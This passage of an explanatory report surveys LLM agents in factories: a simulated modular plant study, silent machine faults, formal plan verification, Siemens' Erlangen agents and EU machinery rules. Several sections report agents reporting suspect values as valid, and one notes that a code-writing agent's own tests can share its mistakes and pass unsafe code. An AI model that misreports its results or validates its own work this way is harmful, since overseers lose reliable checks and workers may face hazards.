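Each module has a server that uses OPC UA, a standard through which industrial machines offer data and functions to other software. The inspection module has one function to load or unload a plate and another to inspect it. The conveyor has only `MovePlate`, whose parameters specify the plate, the side of the hexagon, the direction of travel, and whether the plate starts and ends on the inner or outer belt.

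An MCP server wraps each of a module's functions as a tool. When the agent calls a tool, the server makes the matching OPC UA call and returns the result. Only the server holds the module's network address and the exact form of its functions, while the agent receives each tool's name, description and schema. Engineers who replace a module can therefore update its MCP server without changing the program that runs the agent.

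### The factory state and the list of possible commands

Before each call to the model, software adds a summary of the factory's current state to the prompt. The summary lists where the plates are, which belts are occupied, which blocks remain and what the inspections found. The model therefore doesn't have to work out a plate's position from a long history of earlier commands.

Another program uses the same state to remove physically impossible commands from the agent's tool list. A published screenshot shows a plate waiting beside the recycling module. The agent can then load the plate, move it, or place another plate on the conveyor. The command to remove the blocks becomes available only after the plate is inside the module.

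The machine controllers should reject impossible commands anyway, so this filter mainly prevents wasted attempts. The agents' fixed bounds protect the sequence of operations more than the quality of the product, because the filter doesn't check whether a possible command is sensible. For example, an agent could physically deliver a plate that has failed inspection, and the paper describes only prompt instructions to prevent this.

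People have almost no part in the tests. In one task, an operator has to confirm that an empty block magazine has been refilled before the agent continues.

### One agent, a coordinator or a group of peers

Köhle and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the work. In the simplest, one agent has the tools for every module. In the second, a coordinator runs the conveyor and delegates the other jobs to six specialists, one for each module. In the third, the six module agents work as peers. Each can move plates along its own part of the conveyor and messages the next agent when a plate is on its way.

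Each arrangement attempted nine tasks, ten times each. The first five were routine orders, although one included a refill and another a defective block that the agents had to remove. The sixth involved two orders at once. The last three contained faults that no error message revealed.

| Task | One agent | Coordinator and specialists | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five routine orders | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
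| Two orders at once | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| One module stocked only with defective blocks | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Assembly module reports success but inserts nothing | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Conveyor reports success but the plate doesn't move | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| All tasks | 93% | 87% | 93% |

The overall rates are a poor basis for choosing between the three arrangements because more than half of the runs were routine orders, which every arrangement completed and a conventional program could also handle. On the three fault tasks, the single agent and the peers each solved 24 of 30 runs, and the coordinator solved 19. This ranking also depends on which faults were tested. If the researchers had tested a second conveyor fault instead of the defective blocks, with results similar to those for the first, the coordinator would have solved the most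 fault runs.

The single agent was the fastest, averaging 163 seconds per task, compared with 279 for the coordinator and 353 for the peers. Messages between agents take time, and the peers also had to share the same graphics card.

### The coordinator that kept sending work back

In the task with the defective blocks, the first assembly module held only defective blocks, while the second held good blocks of the same types. The agents received no warning and had to infer the problem from the failed inspections.

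The coordinator sent the plate to the first module, where the specialist inserted the blocks. The plate failed inspection, and the coordinator sent it back to the same module, which inserted more bad blocks. In eight of the ten runs, the coordinator never tried the second module. The failing runs averaged about two million tokens and 1,050 seconds before they timed out. The two successful runs needed 258 and 292 tool calls for an order that takes at least 18.

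The single agent switched modules in all ten runs. In a published extract from its reasoning, it considers whether the first module is producing defective blocks and suggests trying the other just in case.

Köhle and colleagues don't establish why the coordinator failed to do the same. Part of the reason may be its instructions, which specify which module handles each type of block and what to do after an inspection. An agent that followed these rules closely would keep returning to the same place. The coordinator also learned about the modules mostly through its specialists' messages, while the single agent made every call itself.

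Every command in this loop was physically possible, so the filter did not remove any. A rule about the sequence of commands would have worked better. Ordinary code could count failed inspections for each order and, after the third, stop the line or call an operator. In the simulation, the loop wasted perhaps 26 cents' worth of computing at cloud prices. On a real line, it would have occupied the conveyor for more than 17 minutes and used up stock.

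A cap on total tool calls is easier to add, but the right limit is harder to choose. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an analytics agent whose software allows three rounds of tool calls per question. The cap reduced the average number of calls from 11 to 4, and none of 24 checked answers became factually wrong. A factory order leaves less room for such a cap, because an order with one recycling step needs at least 41 calls even when everything else goes well.

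Other agents also repeat themselves after faults, though usually less persistently. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put faults into simulated tasks such as travel booking and file management and ran 1,920 trials with six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials, depending on the type of fault and the model. They rarely repeated a call with identical arguments, so a program that looks only for exact repeats would miss most of these cases.

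### The plate that stayed where it was

In a silent fault, a machine reports success although nothing has happened. In the conveyor task, one stretch of the belt stopped carrying plates clockwise but still reported each move as complete. The agents had to notice the problem and send the plate counterclockwise around the hexagon.

The coordinator managed this in all ten runs. It could view the whole conveyor and left the assembly work to others, so it could concentrate on the route. The single agent handled everything in one growing context and often got stuck retrying the same move. The peer agents each controlled only their own stretch of belt and had to pass information about the blockage from one to the next. Köhle and colleagues give these explanations, which are plausible, but the study didn't test them separately.

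The state summary probably helped the agent solve this task. When the belt returned a success message but the summary still listed the plate at its starting point, the agent could detect the contradiction. Without the summary, the single agent succeeded in two runs of the conveyor task, compared with four with it, and its overall success rate fell from 93% to 88%. Köhle and colleagues call the summary critical for diagnosis, which is a strong word for differences of one or two runs in ten.

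Such a reliable summary would be harder to produce in a real factory. The simulation always has the position of each plate and signals every change, whereas tracking physical plates would require sensors along the belt. If the software relied on the conveyor's own reports instead, and the conveyor reported a move that never happened, the summary would include the false move and the filter would offer commands for the wrong position. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, which draws on several prototypes of modular production, also lists dependence on precise digital representations among the limits of such systems.

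With good sensors, a few lines of code could detect this fault without a language model. The code would compare the reported move with the plate's measured position and raise an alarm after the first failure. A simple search could also find another route around a hexagon. Köhle and colleagues are right that engineers can't list every silent fault in advance, but a general check that each command had its expected effect would catch many of them. They compared the three arrangements only with each other, so the study can't show how much the agents improve on a conventional program with such checks.

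Ordinary checks are attractive because models do not reliably notice silent faults. In Kraishan's October 2026 tests, agents flagged a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also flagged problems in 26.8% of comparable trials with no injected fault, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. Instructing the agents to check every result made no measurable difference.

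Warning the agent isn't enough either. According to *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents still reported a suspect number in 64.4% of the runs in which software had attached a warning to it. A short instruction that permitted the answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. When the surrounding software decided what to do with a failed result, the outcome depended much less on the model. On a conveyor, the software would stop the belt when the position doesn't match, and only then ask the agent for a new route.

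### A program for an engineer to approve

Köhle and colleagues also propose a more cautious use of the same system. An agent would carry out an order in the simulation. Software would record the agent's commands as a program and check the result against the simulated factory. An engineer would then review and approve the program before it ran on real machines.

This changes the agent's role from acting within set limits to proposing a program for approval. Reviewing the program looks practical for orders like these, since 18 to 41 commands are few enough to read. An approved program would also issue the same commands on every run, while a live agent may vary them.

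With a fixed program, the factory would give up the agent's ability to respond to faults during production. A simulation with a working conveyor can't show that the real one is broken. The program would also carry on after a false report of success unless it checked a sensor. A factory could build sensor checks into the program, stop when one failed, and have the agent prepare a new program for approval. The proposal is future work and has no results yet.

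### Tool descriptions instead of a formal model

The agents in this study know the factory only through their prompts, the tool descriptions and the state summary. Many automation researchers would also give them a formal model, such as a capability model. This is an ontology-based description of what each machine can do, with its inputs, outputs and constraints. Experts need a lot of time to write one, and engineers disagree about whether LLM agents still need it.

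Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025), in *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, argue that ordinary tool descriptions may be enough. At Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 three MCP tools. One looked up a spindle speed, one started a real drilling machine, and one sent a mobile robot to carry workpieces between stations. Comments in the code explained what each tool did.

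The model completed all four scenarios it was tested on. When a user asked for a hole of a certain size, the model looked up the speed, drilled the hole and sent the part to assembly in the right order. When the part started at another station, the model added a transport step. When the requested diameter wasn't in the table, it asked the user for another one. When the table didn't contain "stainless steel", it tried "stainless" and continued.

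That last step helped here, but it also shows a risk of relying on the model's interpretation of names. Two metals with similar names can need different speeds, and a wrong guess would look just like a right one. Four scenarios on laboratory equipment can't show how often such guesses go wrong, and the researchers describe the work as an initial validation.

Their approach still allows some strict checks. For example, the code behind a tool can reject a drill wider than 50 mm, regardless of the model's output. Rules that involve more than one tool are harder to enforce. A condition such as "use this only after that" appears only in a text description, so it depends on the model following it.

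### How much a list of valid names can do

Chethan, who works at Siemens Digital Industries Software, tested a simpler aid in May 2026. The agent used the open model Qwen3-32B to answer questions about five simulated factories and a simulated warehouse. In one case, a user asked about faults at the bonding station. The model searched for BOND-1, but the station's name in the database was S4. The search returned no rows, and the agent reported that the station had no failures, although it had the highest rate of recorded faults on the line that week.

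Chethan tested the model on 72 questions, with and without restrictions on the names it could use. When it could enter names as free text, it invented one in 31 cases (43%). When the tools accepted only names from the factory's configuration, it invented none and got all 72 results right.

Most of this benefit, which the paper attributes to an ontology, probably came from the list of names. Chethan acknowledges that a plain list of permitted values would likely have removed most of the errors, but the study didn't test one separately. The ontology is a fairly simple data file without formal logic. As *Template-as-Ontology* (2026) explains, the check at this point is only whether a name such as S1 is a valid station, which doesn't require logical inference.

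An agent can still request the wrong module even if its requests are checked against a list of names. S4, for example, is a bonding station in the simulated aircraft factory and a tablet press in the pharmaceutical one. If the model outputs S3 instead of S4, the request will pass the check because S3 is also on the list.

### Eleven systems in one graph

A stronger reason to use a graph is that different systems often have different names for the same thing. In Chethan's example, a temperature sensor has one name in the engineering drawings, another in the PLC and a third in the production software. An agent that doesn't know the three names refer to one sensor may treat the same reading as three separate facts.

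*Semantic Graph Unification for Industrial Digital Threads* (Chethan, 2026) describes a larger system from August 2026 that addresses this problem. It joins data from 11 simulated sources, including business planning, product design, production, alarms and suppliers, in a graph of about 27,800 triples. Links in the graph record, for instance, that an order in the planning system and a work order on the shop floor are the same job. The system analyses data but does not control any machine.

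Agents query the graph through 287 tools, each containing a tested query. As with the query templates used for process plants, the model chooses a query and fills in its parameters. A language model wrote 23 of the queries, and a person checked each of those before it entered the collection.

The main experiment measured how much the graph's links help to find problems. Statistical programs searched the graph for 16 problems planted in the data, such as a supplier with many rejected parts or an engineering change that led to more defects. The programs found all 16 when every query was available, but only 5 when Chethan blocked the 24 queries that combine data from several systems, so recall fell from 1.00 to 0.31.

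This is good evidence that the data must be joined, but it doesn't show that a graph is the best way to join them. An ordinary database with matching tables might have found the same problems. The simulators also used coordinated identifiers, which made the links easy to create, whereas matching records in real factories often takes guesswork. Chethan built both the data and the test set, so the paper describes the perfect score as a check that the software works as intended.

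The experiment also provides little evidence about language models, because programs did the searching. Chethan expects a model to be more reliable at choosing a query than at writing one, but hasn't tested this. Choosing could be difficult too, since the descriptions of all 287 tools take up about 67,000 tokens.

A formal graph also lets software test every entry against written rules, for example that each work order must have a scheduled start. People review the statistical findings and can approve, reject or defer them, and the software requires a written reason for each rejection. Neither check would suit fast control, because a full update takes about 5.2 seconds, most of it spent testing the rules.

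### Building the graph from the shop floor

The main argument for working without a model is that building one takes a lot of labour. In *Agentic AI-enabled Semantic Commissioning of a Cognitive Digital Twin for Reconfigurable Manufacturing*, Liu, Xu and Polzer (September 2026) try to reduce that labour by having agents build the model. Their system sets up a digital twin of a laboratory cell with two industrial robots and two conveyors.

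A camera first identifies the equipment and its position. Agents running on GPT-5.1 then extract figures from the manuals, such as a robot's maximum payload, and use MCP tools to connect each machine to its live OPC UA data. The results go into a Neo4j knowledge graph, which links each machine's shape, specifications and current readings.

According to Liu and colleagues, the whole process takes about two hours on average, compared with several weeks for a skilled engineer. They don't describe a measured trial of the manual method, so the saving is best read as an estimate. The paper's 97.2% figure covers only the camera's recognition of equipment, and it drops to 73.6% when averaged over stricter requirements for locating each object. Liu and colleagues report no error rate for the specifications or the data connections, although a wrong payload or a link to the wrong robot could do more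 harm than a slightly misplaced outline.

People correct the camera software's result when its confidence is low, for example because one machine hides another, and the system stores the correction. A mistake made with high confidence therefore reaches the graph without review, and so can a number that the model misread in a manual.

The same agents can send commands back to the equipment. Liu and colleagues mention commands that change a robot's feed rate and start safety sequences, but describe no validator or approval step for them. A cautious factory could use the system to build the graph quickly, but keep the write connections closed until an engineer has checked the entries.

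### What software can no longer check without a formal model

Some checks still work without the graph. Code inside a tool can enforce a limit on one value, a list can exclude invented names, and a filter can remove commands that are impossible at the moment. But software cannot check a whole plan before the first command unless someone has written down how the steps affect one another, in a form the software can process.

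Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, show what such an examination can involve. In their design from Pennsylvania State University, a language model plans the work of several robots. Suppose that one robot must move part *a* before another moves part *b*. In temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, the rule is

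¬*b* U *a*

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so *b* may not happen until *a* has happened. Software converts the plan and the rule into state machines and searches every combination of states that the plan can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns the sequence of events that caused it, and the model revises the plan.

This is the same kind of rule that Vieira da Silva and colleagues left as a sentence in a tool description. The difference matters most when robots work in parallel, because small delays can change the order of events. Ten successful runs might all move *a* first, but the search also covers the orders that didn't occur in those runs. A language model helps translate the safety rules from English, so Lim and colleagues require an expert to confirm that each formula means what the operator intended.

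The method uses state machines and doesn't require a knowledge graph. Verification depends mainly on a precise model of the steps and rules, and a knowledge graph is one convenient place to keep it.

Two of the three researchers who argued for tool descriptions in 2025 have since worked on a system that keeps the formal model. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, May 2026) adds language models to a conventional planner. The planner converts a capability graph into logical and numerical constraints and passes them to a solver, which either finds a plan that satisfies them all or identifies a set of conflicting constraints. GPT-4o mini handles most of the conversation. When no plan exists, GPT-4o suggests changes to the graph, and a person must approve each one.

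Of the 23 cases tested on a model of a laboratory production system, 21 met all the criteria. In one of the two failures, a user asked for transport to a station that the conveyor couldn't reach. In two of five repetitions, the assistant suggested changing the destination to station 3, where the part already was, when it should have suggested station 7. With that change, the solver produced a valid plan with no transport in it.

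For the same request, the assistant suggested drilling 5 mm deep because the machine couldn't drill the 2 mm the user wanted. Both changes satisfy the constraints, but either could produce the wrong part. The solver can guarantee that a plan fits the model, but the person approving the plan has to check that it still meets the user's order.

Software may be able to enforce such rules without the model having to read them. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes software at the University of Cambridge that turns an ontology into MCP tools that contain its constraints. An agent can add entries to the graph only through these tools, and a tool that finds a violation returns an explanation so that the agent can correct it. The method was tested by extracting chemical recipes from 30 scientific papers,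 and nobody has yet shown that it works for machine commands. Checking each call would also be weaker than checking a whole plan, because an early command can be valid by itself and still leave no safe way to finish the job.

The May 2026 planner also depends on people to report broken equipment. In one test, the user had to type that the conveyor was defective before the assistant removed it from the graph and the planner found another way to complete the order.

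## Siemens in Erlangen: agents in a working factory

Some of the researchers behind the simulated module factory work for Siemens, which also tries out agents in a real factory, its electronics plant in Erlangen, in southern Germany. The plant has about 1,000 employees and makes drives, frequency converters and other automation equipment. In January 2026, Siemens and the chip company NVIDIA announced that they would build the world's first fully AI-powered factories. In October they presented the first results at Erlangen: an agent that drafts production plans, and a way to prepare the inspection of new circuit boards before the first board is made.

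The Erlangen factory is a more realistic setting than a laboratory printer or a simulated plant, but almost all the evidence comes from Siemens. The company sells the software involved and receives about 3,000 customer visits a year at the factory, so it has good reason to present the results favorably.

### What is in use and what is planned

In its October press release, Siemens says more than 100 AI algorithms are in active use at Erlangen. It doesn't say how many are LLM agents, and the word "algorithm" could cover anything from an image classifier to a demand forecast. According to Siemens' *Gerätewerk Erlangen (GWE)* (2026), a factory profile from May, robots in the logistics centre handle some simple, repetitive tasks.

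| Status in late 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|
| In use | More than 100 AI algorithms; robots for simple logistics tasks |
| Developed and tested in live production | The planning agent; virtual preparation of inspection |
| Under development | A 3D printing cell |
| Planned | More AI applications within months; a logistics and flexible automation centre by 2027; a power electronics development hub and more production space by 2030 |

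The planning agent could arguably go in the first row. Siemens writes that the agent "now supports" planners, but also that the two companies have been testing their applications in live production. Siemens doesn't disclose how many planners use the agent or how many orders it has handled.

Factories are still far from running themselves. EconoTimes' *Siemens Executive Sees AI Raising Factory Automation to 80%* (2026), which draws on Reuters and dpa-AFX, reports that board member Cedrik Neike estimated factory automation at 30% to 40% today and thought it could reach 70% to 80%. His forecast is separate from the results at Erlangen.

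### How the planning agent works

When a new order arrives, a planner has to weigh capacity, materials, delivery dates and the choice of production line. Planners used to do this from experience. The agent now generates several scenarios and shows planners how each would affect a set of performance measures. A digital twin of the whole factory tests the proposals before anyone puts them into effect.

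In an invented example, a customer wants 500 drives by Friday. One scenario might delay another customer's order, and a second might split the drives between two lines. The digital twin could show that the second scenario overloads a test station both lines share. The planner may know from a phone call that the other customer would happily wait a week, but the twin couldn't show that. It also wouldn't detect a wrong delivery date in data it shares with the agent.

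A production plan determines which orders run where and when. Siemens doesn't describe the agent as having any control over machine settings, so a bad plan would mainly cause late orders and idle lines, and the PLCs and interlocks would work as before.

### Who approves a changed plan

Siemens' description suggests that a planner makes the choice, but the company doesn't specify who approves a plan or whether some changes can take effect without approval. Levi (2026) is more definite in a column for the Russian radio station Kommersant FM, titled *«Окончательное решение остается за человеком»* ("The final decision stays with a person"). He repeats the title sentence after describing the planning agent but doesn't attribute it to anyone at Siemens, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from the company.

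The agent therefore most likely proposes plans for approval. The uncertainty matters most for small changes, because a factory could reasonably let software swap two orders on the same line but require a planner's approval before it delays a delivery. Siemens hasn't said publicly whether Erlangen has such a rule, or whether a planner can overrule the digital twin.

### Inspecting boards that don't exist yet

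The second application may not involve an agent. An automatic inspection system must learn to tell good circuit boards from faulty ones. Engineers at Erlangen used to wait for physical prototypes before they could train the system, and they configured the inspection equipment by hand. Preparation took several weeks.

Now AI generates realistic pictures of the board from its digital twin. According to Levi, some show boards without defects and others show possible defects. The inspection system learns from these pictures and later checks the real boards.

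Siemens doesn't report how many real defects such a system misses or how many good boards it rejects. A factory would need both numbers, because the generated pictures may not show every way a board can fail. Siemens could measure the difference by testing a system trained on generated pictures and one trained on prototypes on the same boards.

### Savings without a baseline

| Siemens' figure | What it applies to | Baseline |
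|---|---|---|
| Up to 85% less engineering effort | Virtual production preparation for new circuit boards | No hours given; preparing inspection took "several weeks" |
| Up to 40% shorter time to market | The same boards | None |
| Up to 20% lower costs | Agent-based planning | None, and Siemens doesn't specify which costs |

All three figures are best cases. Siemens writes that its technology "can" achieve them, and EconoTimes accordingly treats them as potential gains. The 85% reduction in engineering effort could save a month of work or a few days. The "several weeks" don't narrow that range much, because they include time spent waiting for prototypes, while engineering effort presumably means hours of work.

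The 20% is hard to interpret without knowing which costs it covers. Siemens puts the factory's normal productivity gain at 7% a year. Cutting all costs by 20% for the same output would raise productivity by 25%, which is more than three years of normal progress. It seems more likely that the 20% applies only to some costs, such as those that planners can influence.

### From a written request to a gripper

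In November 2026, Siemens announced an agent workflow for 3D printing, which it demonstrates with the robot maker AGIBOT. The workflow designs grippers for a humanoid robot. A user describes the task and the object the robot has to handle. The agent selects a type of gripper, adapts its shape in Siemens' design software and simulates it. It then checks how the gripper connects to the robot and handles the object, and prepares the data for printing. The agent accesses the design software's functions through MCP.

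The workflow ends there, whereas AutoMEX also operates the printer. Siemens gives no success rate and doesn't mention testing a printed gripper. A simulation could show that the fingers are too short for the object, but might not show poor bonding between the printed layers.

Siemens also expects the workflow to make engineering accessible to more people, because users no longer have to work with each tool directly. The newcomers may be the least able to recognize a bad design, so an experienced designer should probably review it before anyone prints it. Siemens lists "human responsibility" among the key requirements for industrial use but doesn't explain who would check what.

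The next step is a production cell at Erlangen, which Siemens is developing with EOS, a maker of industrial 3D printers, and AM Solutions, which specializes in finishing printed parts. The cell is meant to combine printing, automation and finishing in one chain and switch easily between parts. Siemens hasn't disclosed whether an agent will choose the print settings or start a build, or who would approve either step.

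### An agent that writes control code

Siemens already sells another agent, the Eigen Engineering Agent, to other companies. It launched the agent in April 2026 for engineers who use TIA Portal, Siemens' software for programming PLCs and configuring automation equipment. According to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*, the agent writes and adapts PLC code, creates test routines and fixes compilation errors. It can also configure drives and networks from a spreadsheet, or generate a whole project from a plain-language description of a machine.

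The agent tests its own work, but its tests can contain the same mistakes as its code. For example, a switch might send a signal while a machine's guard is closed, and the agent might assume that the signal means the guard is open. The code would then let the machine run with the guard open, and it would pass a test based on the same assumption. An engineer with the wiring diagram could spot the error. The agent can also read electrical design files, which may make such mistakes less common.

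In November 2026, Siemens launched a second version for PCS 7, a control system for chemical, pharmaceutical, and oil and gas plants. Engineers can ask the agent, for example, how a temperature signal reaches the shutdown logic. Tracing this by hand can take hours when the documentation is incomplete. The agent also turns lists of sensors, valves and pumps into control modules. It picks a template for each device, fills in details such as alarm limits, and checks the result against the engineering data and the customer's standards. The chemical company BASF is among the first to test it.

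Siemens claims that the TIA Portal version makes work two to five times faster and improves "overall solution quality" by up to 80%, but it doesn't define quality or describe how it measured either figure. For PCS 7, it more cautiously gives an initial estimate of 20% to 60% less time on specific tasks, which would make them 1.25 to 2.5 times as fast. Siemens says the savings depend on the project and the engineer's experience.

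Buyers could test such claims on their own projects in a small trial. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a case study of a different agent, four developers at the automation company AKE Technologies solved real robot-programming tasks with and without AI. A trial that small can't predict the savings elsewhere.

### Approving code and approving an action

Approving code is different from approving an action on a running machine. If an agent proposes opening a cooling valve to 60% now, an operator has to judge that command against the current state of the plant, perhaps within a minute, and the approval covers only that command.

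An engineer who reviews code for the same valve is approving a rule, such as "open the valve to 60% whenever the temperature exceeds 80°C". The engineer has time to test the rule in simulation first, but once it is on the controller, it runs day and night without anyone approving each movement, including in situations the engineer never considered. A mistake in a template, such as a wrong alarm limit, could also spread to hundreds of control modules.

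The PCS 7 version of Eigen has no authority to execute actions in the plant. According to Siemens, it works separately from the running plant, and engineers decide what moves into production through their established testing and approval procedures. For the TIA Portal version, Siemens says that engineers review the output but doesn't describe the same separation. Because engineers also use TIA Portal to load programs onto PLCs, a factory should find out whether the agent can start a load itself.

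### Where the agents get their facts

Siemens documents no knowledge graph in the planning agent, the inspection system, the gripper workflow or either version of Eigen. Eigen does have something similar. Along with general knowledge, it uses the data in a TIA Portal project, which includes code blocks, data types, operator screens and the relationships between them. Chethan, who built the graph of 11 simulated factory systems, works for Siemens, but the company's announcements don't connect that research to these products.

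Autodesk, which makes design software, uses a knowledge graph for safety information. One of its engineers told Edwards, Bauer and colleagues (2026, *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing*) that it does so because the system retrieves the same data in the same way every time, whereas a language model might invent an answer.

### What other companies want from agents

Edwards and colleagues at MIT conducted 33 interviews at 28 organizations, including NASA, Siemens and small manufacturers. (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani write that the study covered more than 30 companies, but that is the number of interviews.) They found that reliability, verification and auditability were central requirements for adopting agents. Most of the companies weren't using fully autonomous agents, and people still validated the AI's suggestions in safety-critical work. The sample wasn't random, so the study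 can't show how common these views are across industry.

The interviewees wanted to test AI against known correct answers and learn how often it fails. Several also needed logs of the AI's output, tool calls they could replay, and a clear display of what each change altered. Siemens meets part of the last requirement in PCS 7, since Eigen proposes changes only where a revised equipment list differs from the old one. Siemens' headline figures are about speed and cost, but the company hasn't published an error rate for Eigen or the planning agent, so a buyer can't tell how much of the time saved will be spent on checking.

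Like Siemens, some interviewees rely on existing approval procedures. A manager at a large defence contractor described putting AI decisions through the same checkpoints as human ones. This works as long as reviewers can keep up. Edwards and colleagues suggest that companies may need extra checks as AI increases the amount and speed of design work. An engineer who used to build 20 control modules a day might now have to review 200.

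Erlangen may also be an unusually easy place to introduce agents, because Siemens has a digital twin of the entire factory and develops industrial software itself. Many interviewees considered scattered, inconsistent data a bigger obstacle than the AI models. One engineer at a large enterprise interviewed 22 experts and found 26 different data sources. A company with machines and software from a dozen suppliers might need years to organize its data before it could expect similar savings.

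Software developers report a similar gap between trials and daily use. In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and ranked their use of agents on a six-level scale. Everything in production was at levels 1 to 3, although four companies were experimenting with more advanced uses. They attribute the gap largely to problems with verification. Siemens could help its customers with verification by publishing how often planners at Erlangen reject the agent's plans and how closely accepted plans match the digital twin's predictions.

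## Machinery law, safety standards and part qualification

In most of the cases so far, the builders of an agent decided what it could change and who checked it. A manufacturer that sells a machine with such an agent in the European Union has less freedom, because the law sets requirements for a machine's controls and stricter ones for learning software that protects people. Engineering standards also limit how often a protective system may fail. For some printed parts, such as those in spacecraft, the customer approves the production process in advance, so an agent has little freedom to change settings.

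### Who assesses a machine that learns

The EU's new rules are in the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. They take effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP. In December 2026, manufacturers therefore still work under the 2006 Machinery Directive.

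Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must show that it meets the health and safety requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Manufacturers do this themselves for most machines, but Annex I lists exceptions in two parts. Products in Part A always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess conformity. For products in Part B, the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirmed in draft minutes that manufacturers can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law.

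Part A includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It also includes machines with such a system built in, although only that system needs the outside assessment. Ordinary safety controllers are in Part B. A manufacturer could therefore approve its own conventional controller that stops a robot when someone approaches, but would need a notified body if a self-evolving system did the same job. The European Union justifies the difference on the grounds that these systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data can make harm more likely and more severe.

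The certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. This matters for LLM agents because a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The regulation's preamble excludes software that can't learn or evolve and only executes certain programmed functions. A fixed language model arguably can't evolve, but it isn't programmed to execute only certain functions. Intertek reads "self-evolving" broadly enough to cover a model that learned before sale and hasn't changed since. A certifier would gain business from this reading, but the reasoning is sensible, because a trained model can be hard to predict even if it learns nothing more.

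An agent's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. Du and colleagues' printability assistant can change the links and scores in its knowledge graph after user feedback, so a manufacturer could hardly call it static. The Commission's guide to the regulation may settle some of these questions, but IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, says the available chapters are drafts that may still change. A manufacturer that wants a language model in a safety function should plan to involve a notified body.

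### Rules for any agent that controls a machine

An agent that performs no safety function must still meet the general rules for control systems. Under the Machinery Regulation, errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer must also prevent the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. For example, a 3D printer manufacturer can let an agent adjust the flow of plastic but not switch off the heater's temperature limit.

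The European Union's machinery regulation normally requires someone to start a machine by deliberately operating a control. But in automatic mode, a machine may start, restart or change its operating conditions without human intervention if this creates no hazard. The regulation requires no approval for each run, so an agent like the one in AutoMEX could probably start a suitably guarded printer by itself. The emergency stop must work in every mode.

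Machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed for varying levels of autonomy must also stay within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Where relevant, the machines must communicate what they are going to do and why. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

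A factory that connects an agent to a machine it already owns may have to repeat the conformity assessment. This applies if the manufacturer didn't foresee the change, the change creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs significant new protective measures. Software changes count as well as physical ones. An agent that varies a nozzle temperature within the firmware's safe limits probably wouldn't trigger this rule, but one that sends a robot along new routes could if the factory then has to install new guards. Manufacturers can spare their customers some of this work by including planned software updates in the original risk assessment.

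### What changed in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of requirements for AI safety components in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, KAN, a German occupational safety and standards body, describes the change as long contentious and introduced at short notice.

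| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for AI-specific requirements in the Machinery Regulation to apply |

The Commission still has to write the requirements due in 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and record-keeping, as well as its rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, authorities will presume that manufacturers who follow the standards for the AI Act meet the corresponding requirements.

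Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, criticise the gap before 2028 because standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. In their example, a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a person, and the driver has no record that could show why. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring a one-year record of safety decisions. But the record is only for showing a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the rules. The Regulation gives the driver no right to see the data, so the criticism still applies.

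The Omnibus also created codes that show which kinds of AI an assessment body is competent to examine under the AI Act, including generative and agentic AI. Machinery has no such code because it now follows its own regulation. A manufacturer should therefore ask a machinery notified body whether it has experience with language models.

### Two agents beside the same printer

Suppose a factory has a 3D printer and a robot that unloads finished parts. One agent suggests the printer's temperature and laser energy. Another uses camera images to decide whether the area is clear of people before the robot moves.

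| | Agent that suggests settings | Agent that clears the robot to move |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Better parts | Preventing injury |
| Likely result of an error | A weak or warped part | The robot may hit someone |
| Safety component | Normally no | Yes |
| Outside assessment of the agent | Normally no | Yes, if its behaviour counts as self-evolving |
| AI-specific requirements by August 2028 | Normally no | Yes, if it is high-risk |

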